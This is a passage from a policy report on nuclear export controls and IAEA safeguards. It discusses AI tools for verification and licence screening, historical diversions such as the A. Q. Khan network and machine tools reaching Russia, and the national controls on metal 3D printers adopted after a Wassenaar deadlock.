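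That rate matters because there are so many images. Suppose each of 1,400 cameras takes a picture every ten minutes, or about 200,000 pictures a day. If the software wrongly flagged one picture in a thousand, and each took a minute to check, inspectors would spend about three and a half hours a day on false alarms. At one in a hundred, they would spend 34 hours. Making the software less sensitive would save time but increase the risk of missing a real movement, which is the more serious error. Seals and material accounts provide some protection if the software misses a movement.

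AI can help check spent fuel by analysing its gamma radiation or the faint blue glow it gives off in water, but Sokolov (2021), in *Summary of the Working Group on AI for Safeguards Verification*, identified accuracy and false alarms as problems here too. AI sometimes matched traditional instruments, but was not accurate enough to work on its own.

AI also helps analysts sort satellite images, scientific papers and other public information. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* warns that biased training data and faked satellite images could mislead these systems. There are no well-known public measurements of their accuracy in IAEA work, or of how well AI finds suspicious patterns in trade data. Without such measurements, it is unclear whether AI would find a hidden plant sooner than an experienced analyst. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear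 Verification* (2025), which came out of a January 2025 meeting in Vienna between agency staff and 30 outside specialists, recommended that the agency develop internal benchmarks for satellite imagery.

The AI system with the best published evidence monitors declared facilities, where the IAEA already has cameras. But the hypothetical workshop is secret and has no IAEA cameras, so AI could help find it only through trade data, satellite images and public documents, where the evidence for AI is weakest.

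The January 2025 report also requires staff to check AI output and bars AI from recommending safeguards conclusions. It describes AI as generating patterns without reasoning, a judgement that looks dated after two years of rapid progress. The concerns it raises about confidentiality and the difficulty of explaining AI output still apply to much better models.

States give the IAEA footage and design information on the understanding that the agency will protect this material, so it cannot simply upload it to a company's chatbot. The agency can run smaller models on its own servers, as it does for the casks, or models with downloadable weights if it has enough computing power. Either kind may be weaker than the best commercial system.

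When software flags a cask, an inspector can check the picture, so it makes little difference how the software found it. An explanation matters more when software flags a state's purchases as inconsistent with its declared nuclear programme, because the government concerned will ask why and the Board will want an answer it can examine. A probability score would not be enough, so analysts would have to trace the finding back to particular shipments and documents. A language model that cites its sources makes this easier, provided someone checks that the sources exist and support the claim.

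About 1,000 people attended the IAEA's Symposium on International Safeguards in Vienna from 9 to 12 November 2026. Its *Scientific Programme* (2026) included the use of AI in verification and the oversight of AI tools throughout their working lives. It also listed 3D printing and AI as examples of disruptive technologies that could undermine safeguards. The 2018 symposium had already treated 3D printing as an emerging challenge, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Holds Safeguards Symposium*.

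The symposium generates ideas but cannot amend the annexes, and its published list of topics did not mention them. Several papers at the previous symposium, in 2022, had called for a review. A lack of money may also hinder new work of any kind. Madden (2026), in *Viewpoint*, reports that Massimo Aparo, who heads the IAEA's safeguards department, described its finances as more strained than ever.

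### Reporting dual-use trade

Bringing Annex II into line with the current trigger list would be the easiest change, because suppliers already license these goods and have the records. The panel called it "relatively low-hanging fruit". But it would not help the IAEA find the secret workshop, because the machines inside are dual-use goods, which the trigger list does not cover.

The panel also raised the possibility of adding dual-use items to Annex II. The IAEA would then learn if a state with no declared enrichment work bought a filament-winding machine, and could ask what it was for. A rough calculation suggests that the paperwork would be manageable, though critics can object that nearly all such sales are innocent and that the reports would overwhelm analysts. If governments reported 20,000 exports of listed machines a year and an analyst could check 20 a day, the checks would take 1,000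 analyst-days, enough work for between four and five full-time analysts. If 1 per cent of the reports needed following up, the agency would have 200 extra cases a year, a noticeable burden given that it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025.

Commercial secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle. NSG governments have not even agreed to give the IAEA their notices of refused exports, and reports of approved sales would reveal far more about their companies' customers. A wider Annex II would also require states outside the NSG to track goods that many of them do not control.

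Voluntary reporting would avoid some of these difficulties. In 1993 the Board endorsed a Voluntary Reporting Scheme for trade in nuclear material and exports of specified equipment, after some governments had resisted a universal duty to report. The scheme's equipment list is separate from Annex II, and the Board can amend it without using Article 16, as it did in 1994 and 1996. Goodman and Stern suggest reviving the scheme and updating the list, partly as a step towards amending Annex II. However, by the time of the IAEA's report for 2022, 35 states and the European Union had committed to take part but few had submitted reports, apparently because the Additional Protocol had replaced the scheme for most purposes.

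A voluntary scheme could work even if a government that wanted to hide something refused to take part, because the useful reports come from the exporter. The main producers of the machines would need to join, though, since a buyer could turn to any that did not. Companies and their governments can already share information about suspicious enquiries through the IAEA's Procurement Outreach Programme, but this depends on a company noticing something odd. Routine reports would also include orders that looked normal to each seller but formed a pattern when the IAEA put them together.

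The scheme would work best with a short list of specialised machines, such as flow-forming and filament-winding machines, rather than the whole dual-use list. States would have fewer sales to report, and the IAEA would learn more from each one than from the sale of an ordinary five-axis mill. Even this list would miss machines that a state builds itself or buys from a domestic manufacturer. It would also miss metal printers, which the NSG does not list, unless the Board added them separately.

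A few supplier governments could test the idea before taking it to the Board. They could confidentially give the IAEA several years of export records for these machines, and its analysts could count how many raised a question that the agency's existing information had not. If almost none did, there would be little reason to ask companies for more data. If the records pointed to even one or two workshops that inspectors had not known about, the governments would have a much stronger case.

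## Licensing, interdiction and diversion across borders

Stopping one bad sale can require an exporter, a licensing office, an intelligence service, customs officers in several countries and a court. Each has part of the information, and smugglers succeed when those parts aren't shared. In the diversions to Iraq, through the A. Q. Khan network and to Russia, somebody often knew enough to raise the alarm, but that person seldom had the power to stop the shipment.

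### From order to licence

The exporter is the first to decide whether a product is on a control list. It has the drawings and test results, and the licensing office normally works from the figures the exporter supplies. A large machine-tool maker employs people to check its products against the list. A dealer reselling a ten-year-old grinder may also need a licence, but have no test results and no one who has read the list.

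The exporter also has to judge the buyer. A workshop that makes bathroom fittings has little use for a five-axis mill accurate to a few micrometres. But a trading company that plans to resell the mill can truthfully give its registration, address and bank details, and lie only about where the machine will end up.

A licensing officer can compare an application with earlier ones, intelligence reports and other governments' refusals, but still relies on documents that the buyer wrote. Officers also have many applications to check. *Arming the Enemy* (Morozova, Możański and Popovych, 2026) reports that Poland has issued nearly 4,000 export approvals for dual-use numerically controlled machines since 2022, almost 600 of them for end users in Türkiye. Türkiye has a large engineering industry, so most of those sales may be legitimate. Spending one extra day on each of the 600 files would take one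 officer between two and three years.

### Catch-all notices and refused exports

Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) added a catch-all provision to their guidelines at their 2004 Plenary in Göteborg. Under this provision, each government should require a licence for an unlisted item if all or part of it is, or may be, intended for a nuclear explosive activity. Typically, an intelligence service links a buyer to a weapons programme, and the licensing office then tells the exporter it needs a licence. In many countries, an exporter that knows of such a link must report it without waiting for a notice.

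The weakness is that a company receiving an order may not know that the government suspects the buyer. A government office that wants to protect its source may warn only the company it knows the buyer has approached, and a competitor can accept the same order a week later in good faith.

The United States also publishes the names of some risky customers on its Entity List. According to LexBlog, machines made by Haas Automation, a Californian company, could go to most buyers without a licence, but sales to companies on the list required one. Publishing a name warns every supplier at once, but it also warns the buyer, who can register a new company to get around the listing.

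If a government refuses to license a dual-use export, it notifies the other NSG members. Under a rule dating from 1992, they should not approve such a transfer without first consulting the government that refused it. Suppose Germany refuses to license the sale of a grinding machine to a trading company, and the company then tries to buy one from Japan. Japanese officials find the notice in the NSG's information-sharing system, which the United States runs, and ask Germany for its reasons. They may still approve the sale, because the rule requires only consultation.

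A denial notice helps only if there was a formal refusal. If the exporter withdraws its application after a discouraging phone call, there may be nothing to circulate. A buyer can also change its name or turn to a supplier outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). The NSG only encourages members to share information about catch-all refusals, so warnings are weakest for the purchases that are hardest to predict.

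According to the NSG's history, circulated by the IAEA, almost all refusals have concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. A broker in a country with a good record is therefore less likely to appear in refusal notices. Members also compare methods at a meeting of licensing and enforcement experts, which reports to the Plenary through the chair of the information-exchange meeting.

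### At the border and afterwards

A customs officer sees a declaration with a tariff code, weight, value and recipient. Tariff codes describe what a machine does, not how accurately, so a mill that needs a licence can have the same code as one that does not. The officer needs access to the licensing office's records to tell them apart. When Morozova and colleagues asked the revenue office for Poland's Wielkopolska region for data on machine-tool exports and sanctions violations, it replied that it had none and never had.

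Transshipment, the transfer of cargo between ships on the way to its destination, makes interdiction harder. Officials at the transshipment port may not have seen the original licence application or the contract with the final buyer. The port's revenue also depends on moving containers quickly.

After delivery, the supplier government can visit the machine only with the host country's consent. The builder often has better information, because owners need repairs, spare parts and, for some machines, unlock codes. OFAC (2025), the US Treasury's sanctions office, found that between December 2019 and March 2022 the builder Haas indirectly supplied one machine, 13 orders of parts and seven authorisation codes to blocked Russian entities. A distributor had obtained the codes. OFAC judged the checks inadequate and noted that all eight end users were companies in Russia's defence sector or had links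 to such companies. The requests could have revealed where the machines were, but nobody used them to cut off support.

The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, also charged Haas over 41 sales of parts worth about $29,254 in total. The parts were for servicing machines worth far more, at Entity List companies in China and Russia. Haas agreed to combined penalties of about $2.5 million and continuing audits, according to BIS.

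Prosecutions usually come years after the goods have shipped. The Insider's *U.S. court hands Armenian citizen two years in prison* (2026) describes a scheme that sent American goods to Russia through Armenia from February 2022 to August 2024. The court sentenced Kamo Kirakosyan to two years and two months in September 2026. In October, another man faced charges over electronic components that allegedly reached Russia through a front company in Hong Kong, according to the US Department of Justice's *Russian National Arrested and Extradited to New York* (2026). Such cases may deter other brokers, but they do not recover goods that have already reached a foreign factory.

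### What Resolution 1540 requires

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* applies to every state, including those outside the supplier groups. The Council adopted it on 28 April 2004, less than three months after Khan's televised confession. States must not help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must pass and enforce laws against these actors' attempts to obtain them. They must also secure sensitive materials and police their borders.

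The trade provisions in the UN Security Council's text require states to control exports, transit, transshipment and re-export, as well as the financing and transport of sensitive goods. States must also have end-user controls and penalties for violations. These duties apply to equipment and technology covered by relevant treaties and multilateral arrangements or by national control lists, so a metal printer or AI model that appears on no list falls largely outside them.

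No single figure shows how fully states comply. By March 2026, 157 of the UN's 193 members (81 per cent) had named a national contact point, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), but naming an official is much easier than inspecting containers. UNODA also reports that six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have export-control laws. The six include Singapore and Malaysia, which have some of the region's busiest transshipment ports.

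The Council's 1540 Committee keeps a table for each state, with an "X" where it has found a relevant measure. The committee warns in *1540 Matrices* that an "X" does not mean the state has fully met the obligation. Counting the marks would measure laws on paper more than enforcement. The committee has begun updating the tables for a comprehensive review in 2027. In August 2025, according to the United Nations, South Korea called on the committee to consider whether the template, last revised in 2017, was still adequate given new technology.

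The committee has also had trouble doing its own work. In *The United Kingdom reiterates its call for all states to fully implement* (2025), the UK government complained that objections from some members had kept the committee's experts away from outreach events. In March 2026 the United States gave the annual briefing as that month's Council president, because the Council had not yet appointed the year's committee chairs. The group of experts also had vacancies.

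### Iraq before 1991

Iraq's buyers used front companies and sometimes bought the supplier. In 1987 Iraqi interests acquired Matrix Churchill, a machine-tool maker in Coventry. British ministers approved exports of its lathes to Iraq as general industrial equipment, although intelligence reports had linked orders to munitions factories. After the 1991 war, IAEA inspectors found the company's machines at sites connected with the nuclear programme.

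British customs prosecuted three former executives, but the trial collapsed in November 1992 after evidence from Alan Clark, a former trade minister, undermined the claim that the company had misled the government. One of the executives had been giving information to British intelligence. Officials had warning signs and ministers wanted the trade, so a longer control list would not have solved this problem.

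Interdiction worked better in a smaller case, in which an American manufacturer reported a suspicious enquiry about specialised capacitors. US and British customs officers had the time and legal powers to investigate. They ran an undercover operation for about 18 months and seized the Iraq-bound capacitors at Heathrow in March 1990. That same year a German engineer supplied Iraq with about 20 carbon-fibre tubes for centrifuges. So few tubes are easy to hide among ordinary industrial cargo, and a buyer can learn from each one how to make more.

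### The A. Q. Khan network

Khan's network divided the work among countries so that few suppliers saw the whole project. Libya ordered parts for 10,000 centrifuges. A factory in Malaysia agreed to make 14 types of component for about 13 million ringgit (then about $3.4 million). The company said it believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. According to Malaysian police, it sent four consignments to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003. There the network could change the paperwork before sending the goods on to Libya.

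American and British intelligence had penetrated the network. In October 2003 they arranged for the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship travelling from Dubai to Libya, to divert to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed five containers of centrifuge parts. The search missed another container of components, even though the agencies had informants, the ship's name and the owner's cooperation. Libya announced in December that it was giving up its weapons programmes, and its government reported the missed container when it arrived in March 2004.

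Malaysia did not pass a general law on strategic exports until 2010. Even under such a law, the factory might have avoided a licence by describing the parts as oilfield equipment. A drawing that showed unusual materials and tolerances would have been better evidence than the invoice, but only if someone with nuclear expertise saw it.

Courts later had to work around the secrecy that had made the interception possible. Pakistan pardoned Khan in 2004. In 2007 the Swiss government ordered the destruction of files in the case against the Tinners, a family of engineers who had worked for the network and had also cooperated with American intelligence. It did so partly because the files contained weapon designs. In 2012 a Swiss court sentenced the Tinners to time they had already served in custody.

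### Machine tools reaching Russia

The diversion of machine tools to Russia since 2022 is evidence about sanctions rather than nuclear proliferation, because Russia already has nuclear weapons and the reported deliveries mostly concern conventional arms. But the goods overlap with those on the NSG's list, and outsiders can use customs records to test how well they can be traced.

Estimates of the total differ. *Europe and China have sold Russia US$18 billion worth of machines* (Kryzhnyi, 2025) reports an estimate by the Economic Security Council of Ukraine, a non-governmental organisation, that Russia bought more than 22,000 numerically controlled machines, components and consumables worth $18.2 billion between January 2023 and July 2024. That averages about $827,000 an item, which is surprisingly high given that the items include consumables.

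Euromaidan Press cites the Russian investigative outlet *Istories*, which found at least $68 million of imported machines and parts in 2023. The Ukrainian figure works out at about $11.5 billion a year, roughly 170 times as much. The lower figure is probably an undercount because of incomplete documents and misclassified imports, but a gap this large suggests that the two counts measured different things.

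China's share is also uncertain. Reports on the Ukrainian group's research put it at more than half of machines and components (Kyiv Post) or 80–90 per cent of machine-tool imports (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Chinese cos. become leading supplier of CNC machinery for Russian defence sector*).

Morozova and colleagues found at least 48 deliveries from Türkiye to Russia of machine tools made at DMG Mori's factory in Pleszew, Poland. One, a used lathe worth over $80,000, arrived in November 2024. When the journalists posed as a supplier to the Russian army, a Turkish broker offered them a machine of the same make. He said new machines had become riskier because he had to name the end user, and suggested one that a Turkish company had barely used. DMG Mori denies any involvement in illegal exports but says it cannot rule out that third parties acquire and export its machines.

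The broker's answer suggests that licensing works to some extent. Checks on new machines push buyers towards used ones, and the supplier government then loses its best source of information. C4ADS (2024), a Washington research organisation, had already found brokers supplying second-hand machines, with China, Hong Kong, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates as the main concerns. An analyst quoted in OCCRP's *EU Citizen's Company Sent Sanctioned Equipment to Russian Defense Firms* likewise considers sanctions effective against direct sales from the EU, but considers re-export far easier.

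The 48 deliveries cannot be matched directly with Poland's 600 approvals for Türkiye, because a machine may have been in a Turkish factory for years before 2022 or come from a dealer in another country. A brand name shows who made a machine, but not who exported it or broke the law. To connect the records, investigators would need the machine's serial number on the licence, on each customs declaration and in the manufacturer's service file.

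Even complete EU export records would omit some sales. Euromaidan Press' *Russia acquires European and Chinese machine tools worth $ 18 billion* reports that Russia obtained at least 57 machines, worth over $26.5 million, from European makers' subsidiaries in other countries. ZN.UA's *Machine tools for Iskanders* describes machines with Siemens and Fanuc control systems still appearing in Russia in 2025 and 2026. In such cases, an investigator may have to trace the control unit separately from the machine.

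NV's *German equipment reached Russia despite EU ban* cites Russian import data for 2024–2025 with 161 records for the measuring-instrument maker Mahr, worth about €2.2 million, and 16 for the machine-tool maker Spinner, worth nearly €6.8 million. The average record was worth about €14,000 for Mahr and €425,000 for Spinner. A threshold based on value would therefore catch the machine tools but miss most of the instruments that workshops use to check their parts.

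In April 2026 the EU banned exports of numerically controlled machines to Kyrgyzstan, rather than continuing to judge each buyer there. According to Ropes & Gray's *The EU's 20th sanctions package against Russia*, this was the first use of a power the EU had held since June 2023. Draft EU data in RFE/RL's *Kyrgyzstan May Be First State Targeted Under EU Anti‑Circumvention Rules* showed exports of the affected goods to Kyrgyzstan up by nearly 800 per cent on pre-invasion levels. Kyrgyz exports of them to Russia had risen by about 1,200 per cent. A Kyrgyz minister objected that percentages mislead when trade starts very low. That is a fair objection, since a rise from two machines to 18 is also 800 per cent, but it is harder to explain why exports to Russia rose in parallel.

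The ban may also cover fewer machines than the EU's announcement suggests. The announcement, EEAS's *Russia’s war of aggression against Ukraine*, refers to "any computer numerical control machine", but Interfax's *EU activates anti-circumvention tool for first time* (2026) gives the tariff code for machining centres. Lathes and grinders have other codes, so a broker could look for a lathe instead unless another restriction covers lathes.

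### AI in licensing and customs work

Much of this work is comparing documents, which AI can do quickly. A model could check a data sheet against the control list, find companies that share an address, or flag an order that does not suit the buyer's business. Morozova and colleagues mention a Russian importer with two employees and an income of about $1 million in 2024. An officer reading that file might notice the pattern, and software could search for it in thousands of files.

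Ordinary screening depends more on names. UNODA reports that the delivery company DHL checks shipments, customers and vendors against UN, American and EU sanctions lists. Such checks catch companies that are already listed. OTL, a Turkish company that sent a Polish-made grinder to Russia in July 2024, came under EU sanctions only in 2025, so a check against the EU list would not have identified it at the time. The Russian importer had been on an American list since 2023, which is a good reason to screen both the sender and the recipient.

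Few public results exist for AI in this field, and most concern tariff codes. *ATLAS* (Yuvraj and Devarakonda, 2025) tested language models on products from US customs rulings. Its specially trained model gave the full ten-digit code correctly 40 per cent of the time and the first six digits 57.5 per cent of the time. GPT-5 scored 15 points lower on the full code. Models have improved greatly since, so these scores are a poor guide to what the best could do in late 2026. Even a correct tariff code would not show whether a milling machine is accurate enough to need a nuclear export licence.

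Screening software could be useful well before it was accurate enough to make licensing decisions. Suppose 30 of 600 approved machines are later diverted, and the software flags 80 per cent of those sales along with 10 per cent of the legitimate ones. It would flag 24 diversions and 57 legitimate sales, so reviewers would study 81 files instead of 600, and nearly a third would be real cases. A flag would be a good reason to ask more questions, but not to refuse a licence automatically. At a port handling a million legitimate consignments, the same 10 per cent false-alarm rate would mean 100,000 unnecessary inspections.

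A government could use the Russian trade records to test such a tool. It would take licence applications from 2022 to 2024, remove everything it learned later, and have both the software and experienced officers rank them by risk. It could then compare the rankings with the machines that turned up in Russia. The test would understate the risk of some applications, because undiscovered diversions would count as honest sales. It would also become less reliable as brokers used AI to write more convincing orders and remove the inconsistencies that officers look for.

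### A machine, a powder, a file and a hosted service

Controls on a machine tool, a metal powder, a build file and access to an AI model fail at different points.

| | Large machine | Metal powder | Build file | Hosted AI service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before supply | Officers can check its accuracy, buyer and site | Officers can check the alloy, grain size and quantity | An engineer must work out what the file makes | The provider can check the account and payment details |
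| At the border | Customs can open the crate and read the serial number | Customs can take a sample | Nothing passes through customs | Nothing passes through customs |
| After supply | Officials can visit, and the builder sees requests for service | The buyer uses it up and orders more | The recipient can copy it without telling anyone | The provider can examine logs and close the account |
| Main way round the control | Resale as a used machine | Several small orders through different buyers | Sending it through a subcontractor | A false identity or a model with downloadable weights |

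Export controls are easiest to enforce on machines, because a government has several chances to stop a shipment. The Russian cases show that governments can miss many of those chances, but the same buyer would have had far less trouble getting a digital file.

A hosted AI service is easier to control than a file because the model stays with the supplier. A government can rarely recover a machine once it has arrived, but an AI provider can end a customer's access in the middle of a project. This advantage holds only if the provider recognises the customer and the customer cannot download a comparable model.

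Powder falls between the two in how easily it can be traced. A laboratory can identify the alloy, and some fine titanium and aluminium powders need extra shipping documents because carriers treat them as dangerous goods. But a drum of powder has no service history, as a machine does, and a buyer can mix batches from several suppliers. Regular orders help with tracing only if the same office sees enough of them to recognise a pattern.

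The best time to stop a build file from being diverted is before anyone sends it. The company can restrict who opens the design, keep a record of copies and check foreign subcontractors. Once a recipient has saved a copy offline, investigators may be able to find it only through a printer, a finished part or an informant.

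## National controls adopted without full consensus

Britain, the EU, the United States, Norway and New Zealand control metal printers like those in entry 2B510, although no supplier group has agreed to list them. These governments discussed the subject with other suppliers, could not get every member's consent, and wrote matching entries into their own laws. The supplier groups' rules have always allowed each government to control more than the agreed lists require.

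### How one government can block a decision

The printer controls grew out of discussions in the Wassenaar Arrangement, the 42-member group for conventional arms and dual-use goods. As in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), any one government can block a proposal by withholding consent. The plenary meets once a year, so an objection there can delay a proposal by a year. Members cannot easily remove a government that keeps objecting. Wassenaar has no expulsion procedure, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. Any expulsion would need the consent of all 42 members, including the one facing it.

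The objecting government does not have to defend its position in public. WTO's *International export regulations and controls* notes that members keep their deliberations "in strict confidence". They also publish no record of who opposed what, so outsiders depend on accounts from other governments and from researchers with good contacts. Many of the governments that describe Russia's conduct are also supporting Ukraine against it, so readers have reason to look for detail in their accounts.

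### What is known about Russia's conduct

The evidence is strongest for Wassenaar, though the deadlock did not begin immediately after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. That year, governments submitted 105 proposals for changes to the Wassenaar lists and agreed on several, including new entries for submarine motors and supersonic flight technology. Brockmann reports in *The multilateral export control regimes* that members were still discussing 3D printing at the end of the year and would probably have needed more time whatever the political situation. Russia therefore does not explain the whole delay on 3D printing.

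Later accounts blame Russia directly. In May 2024 Valdis Dombrovskis, then the EU's top trade official, said the formal adoption of controls agreed at multilateral level had been "blocked by Russia" (Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024)). *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a review of 2025 by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, attributes Wassenaar's failure to agree on several list additions to a Russian veto. *EU updates dual-use control list*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes the EU's 500-series entries, which include the printers, as items blocked at the multilateral level. A Montenegrin government document, quoted in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025), also accuses Russia of obstructing the admission of new members "for some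 time".

According to CSIS, Russia wants to keep its international status, ensure that Wassenaar is not directed against it, and stop proposals that could harm its economic or security interests. Any member might use a veto for the last reason. Since 2022, however, most of the other members have been trying to weaken Russia's arms industry, and have used the regimes' control lists to help decide what to stop selling to Russia.

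There is much less evidence about the NSG. In a June 2026 backgrounder, SIPRI says Russia has vetoed new list items in the NSG, Wassenaar and the Missile Technology Control Regime, but the failed proposals it describes are all from Wassenaar. Brockmann reports that the NSG's 2022 Plenary could not agree on a public statement, and a SIPRI review of 2023 found that all three regimes had difficulty agreeing on statements, chairs and new list categories.

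The NSG nevertheless amended its lists every year from 2022 to 2025, which it could not have done if Russia had objected. Russia is not publicly known to have blocked any specific nuclear proposal. The public record does not show whether Russia would accept corrections to entries on centrifuges and heavy water but refuse new categories, or whether nobody has formally proposed a new category.

### How four governments came to control one printer

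In March 2024 Britain added metal printers to its national control list under the number PL9015, along with quantum computers and semiconductor equipment. The United States followed in September 2024 with entry 2B910. BIS's *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024) describes the new controls as covering technologies on which its international partners had reached "broad technical agreement".

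The American rule requires a licence for every destination, but under a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls, exporters can ship a listed item without applying for one if the destination country has an equivalent control on that item. This gives governments an incentive to adopt the same controls, because their companies can then buy American equipment with less delay.

BIS decides eligibility for this licence exception item by item. Its *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations*, last modified on 2 December 2024, lists only five foreign destinations for metal printers (Britain, Italy, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands) but fourteen for quantum computers. Governments that had introduced controls on quantum technology had often not yet done so for printers.

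Several EU member states had adopted national lists that differed in wording and coverage, and Dombrovskis warned that goods controlled in one country could move freely to another and leave the EU from there. The Commission can amend the common list by itself, but only to reflect commitments that member states have accepted as members of the regimes. Mondaq's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* explains that the Commission had suggested using this power for items that some regime members had blocked.

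The member states supplied the missing commitment themselves on 23 May 2025, when they informed the Commission that they had all accepted further controls, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) contains that wording and added the printers and other items to the common list. Its legal basis is therefore a promise by 27 governments rather than a decision by Wassenaar, and an exporter might ask a court whether that is enough. Cyprus also has to apply the printer entry, although it does not belong to Wassenaar. The Commission adopted the regulation in September. The European Parliament and the Council then had two months to object, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*, and it took effect on 15 November.

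New Zealand's control had taken effect two weeks earlier, on 30 October 2025. Britain then replaced its PL numbers with the EU's. The Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/30* (2025) explains that EU controls apply directly in Northern Ireland, so separate British entries meant two sets of rules within one country. For a month, the same printer was listed as 2B510 in Northern Ireland and PL9015 in Great Britain.

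| | United States | New Zealand | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printer entry | 2B910 | 2B901 | 2B510 | 2B510 (formerly PL9015) |
| First controlled | September 2024 | October 2025 | November 2025 (earlier in some member states) | March 2024 |
| Who must comply | Exporters, and foreign owners who re-export American printers | Exporters | Exporters in 27 states, and brokers | Exporters |
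| Where a licence is needed | Everywhere, except destinations that qualify for the exception | Everywhere, unless an exemption applies | Outside the EU | Everywhere, unless an open general licence applies |

In the EU and British lists, the first digit after the letter normally shows where a control came from. A 0 means Wassenaar, as in machine-tool entry 2B001, and a 2 means the NSG, as in 2B201. The new entries use 5, which is why they are called the "500 series". The United States and New Zealand use 9 instead.

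The American and European printer entries open with almost the same words, but the related controls differ more. New Zealand added entry 1C913 in July 2026. MFAT's *New Zealand Strategic Goods List (NZSGL) July 2026 Explanatory Statement of Amendments* (2026) describes it as covering inoculants (additives that refine the grain of the metal) for printing powder. The entry looks like the counterpart of the EU's 1C513, but the EU's summary describes 1C513 as covering certain metal powders. An exporter of either product would have to read both texts in full. The same New Zealand update renumbered several semiconductor entries so that their last digits match the American and European ones, but it did not renumber the printer entry.

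### One printer, four exporters

Suppose companies in Ohio, Bavaria, Bristol and Auckland sell the same laser 3D printer. It has an inert chamber, a camera that follows the laser, and feedback control, so it meets all the conditions of 2B510 and its foreign equivalents. Each company receives orders from Italy, France, Türkiye and China.

| Exporter | Italy | France | Türkiye | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
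| Ohio | No application, but a special customs code | Licence, with approval presumed | Licence, with approval presumed | Licence, with refusal presumed |
| Bavaria | No licence | No licence | Licence | Licence |
| Bristol | Licence, unless an open general licence applies | Licence, unless an open general licence applies | Licence | Licence |
| Auckland | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit |

The Ohio company can use the exception for Italy but not for France, because BIS's December 2024 table does not list France for printers. The table predates the EU regulation, so it leaves out most of the EU countries that now control the printer. A customs notice, *New BIS License Type C70*, names seven countries for the exception as a whole, including France and Germany, so an exporter who did not check the table might assume that both qualified for printers.

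For the other orders, the starting point for an American licence decision depends on the buyer's country. Thomas (2024), in *New Export Controls on Critical Technologies Announced*, writes that officials generally presume approval for Wassenaar members other than Malta, Russia and Ukraine. They presume refusal for countries of national security concern, including China, and for countries under American arms embargoes. They judge the rest case by case. Türkiye is a Wassenaar member, so officials start by presuming approval for a Turkish buyer, even though journalists have traced Polish-made machine tools through Türkiye to Russia. The licence requirement still gives officials a chance to examine the buyer.

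The Bristol company may be able to use an open general licence, which lets a registered exporter ship certain goods without applying each time. Britain revised six of these licences in December 2025 to reflect the new entries, according to the Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/33* (2025). The company would have to check that the licence covers its printer and destination.

The obligations also differ after the sale. If the Italian buyer resells the Ohio printer to a firm in Finland, the American exception still applies, because it covers re-exports among eligible destinations. If the buyer resells it to Türkiye, it needs both an American re-export licence and an Italian export licence. A Bavarian printer with little American content would need only the Italian licence. A buyer who expects to resell a machine might therefore prefer the European model, even though both are on a control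 list.

If the Bavarian company and an Italian competitor sold a version without feedback control, it would fall outside 2B510 and need a licence only under a catch-all. EU law lets each member state decide whether exporters must apply when they only suspect that an unlisted item is for a weapons programme or another prohibited use. Official Journal of the European Union (2026) lists 15 member states that have adopted such a rule, including Italy, 11 that have not, including Germany, France and the Netherlands, and one, Belgium, that has done so in part. The Italian company would therefore have to apply if it suspected such a use, while the Bavarian company would have to act only if it knew of one or the authorities notified it.

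Controls on services are even less consistent. The September 2024 rule exempts some transfers of technology to foreigners inside the United States so that research already under way can continue. MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *MFAT seeks submissions on strengthening New Zealand's Export Controls regime* explains that New Zealand's law covers electronic documents sent abroad but not other intangible transfers, a gap the government has proposed to close. An Auckland engineer might need a permit to email a controlled production drawing to an overseas customer, but not to explain it to that customer over a video call.

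### Speed, coverage and competition

The national route was quick for Britain but not for the group. CSIS estimates that Wassenaar can take up to three years to add a new technology. Wassenaar members were discussing 3D printing by late 2022, and the EU-wide entry took effect almost exactly three years later. The national route mainly let willing governments start earlier and made it possible for the EU to act.

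Adopting a control early can put a country's own companies at a disadvantage. In its December 2024 table, BIS did not recognise Germany as having an equivalent control on metal printers, although several leading makers are German. An American company bidding against a German maker for a Brazilian order may have needed a licence when its competitor did not. The EU regulation removed most of that difference, but it came more than 14 months after the American rule.

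Industry groups have mostly complained about mismatched rules rather than about export controls themselves. CSIS reports that VDMA, which represents more than 3,600 German and European engineering companies, wanted Wassenaar members to adopt the proposals already under discussion despite any Russian veto. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU pointed out that smaller companies struggle with conflicting national rules.

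The more serious drawback is incomplete coverage. Counting the American, European, British and New Zealand rules, and Norway's, which BIS recognises, 31 governments control these printers, and others may do so too. Wassenaar has 42 members, and CSIS notes that Taiwan, Singapore and Israel, which are not members, have adopted controls similar to its list. A control adopted nationally reaches all these governments only if its supporters persuade each one separately.

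The loss is smaller for metal printers than those totals suggest. China makes many of them, but its application to join Wassenaar stalled, according to SIPRI, so a unanimous decision there would not have committed China either. Russia might have been formally committed, but it would hardly have refused to supply its own arms industry.

The calculation is different for a nuclear entry because a consensus in the NSG also commits China and Russia, which are both members. The 31 governments known to have a printer control are all among the NSG's 48 members, and the other 17 have no known control. Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia might well join a similar effort on a nuclear item. But if Russia and China stayed out, a buyer refused by everyone else could still turn to two of the world's largest nuclear exporters.

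### Whether the regimes suffer

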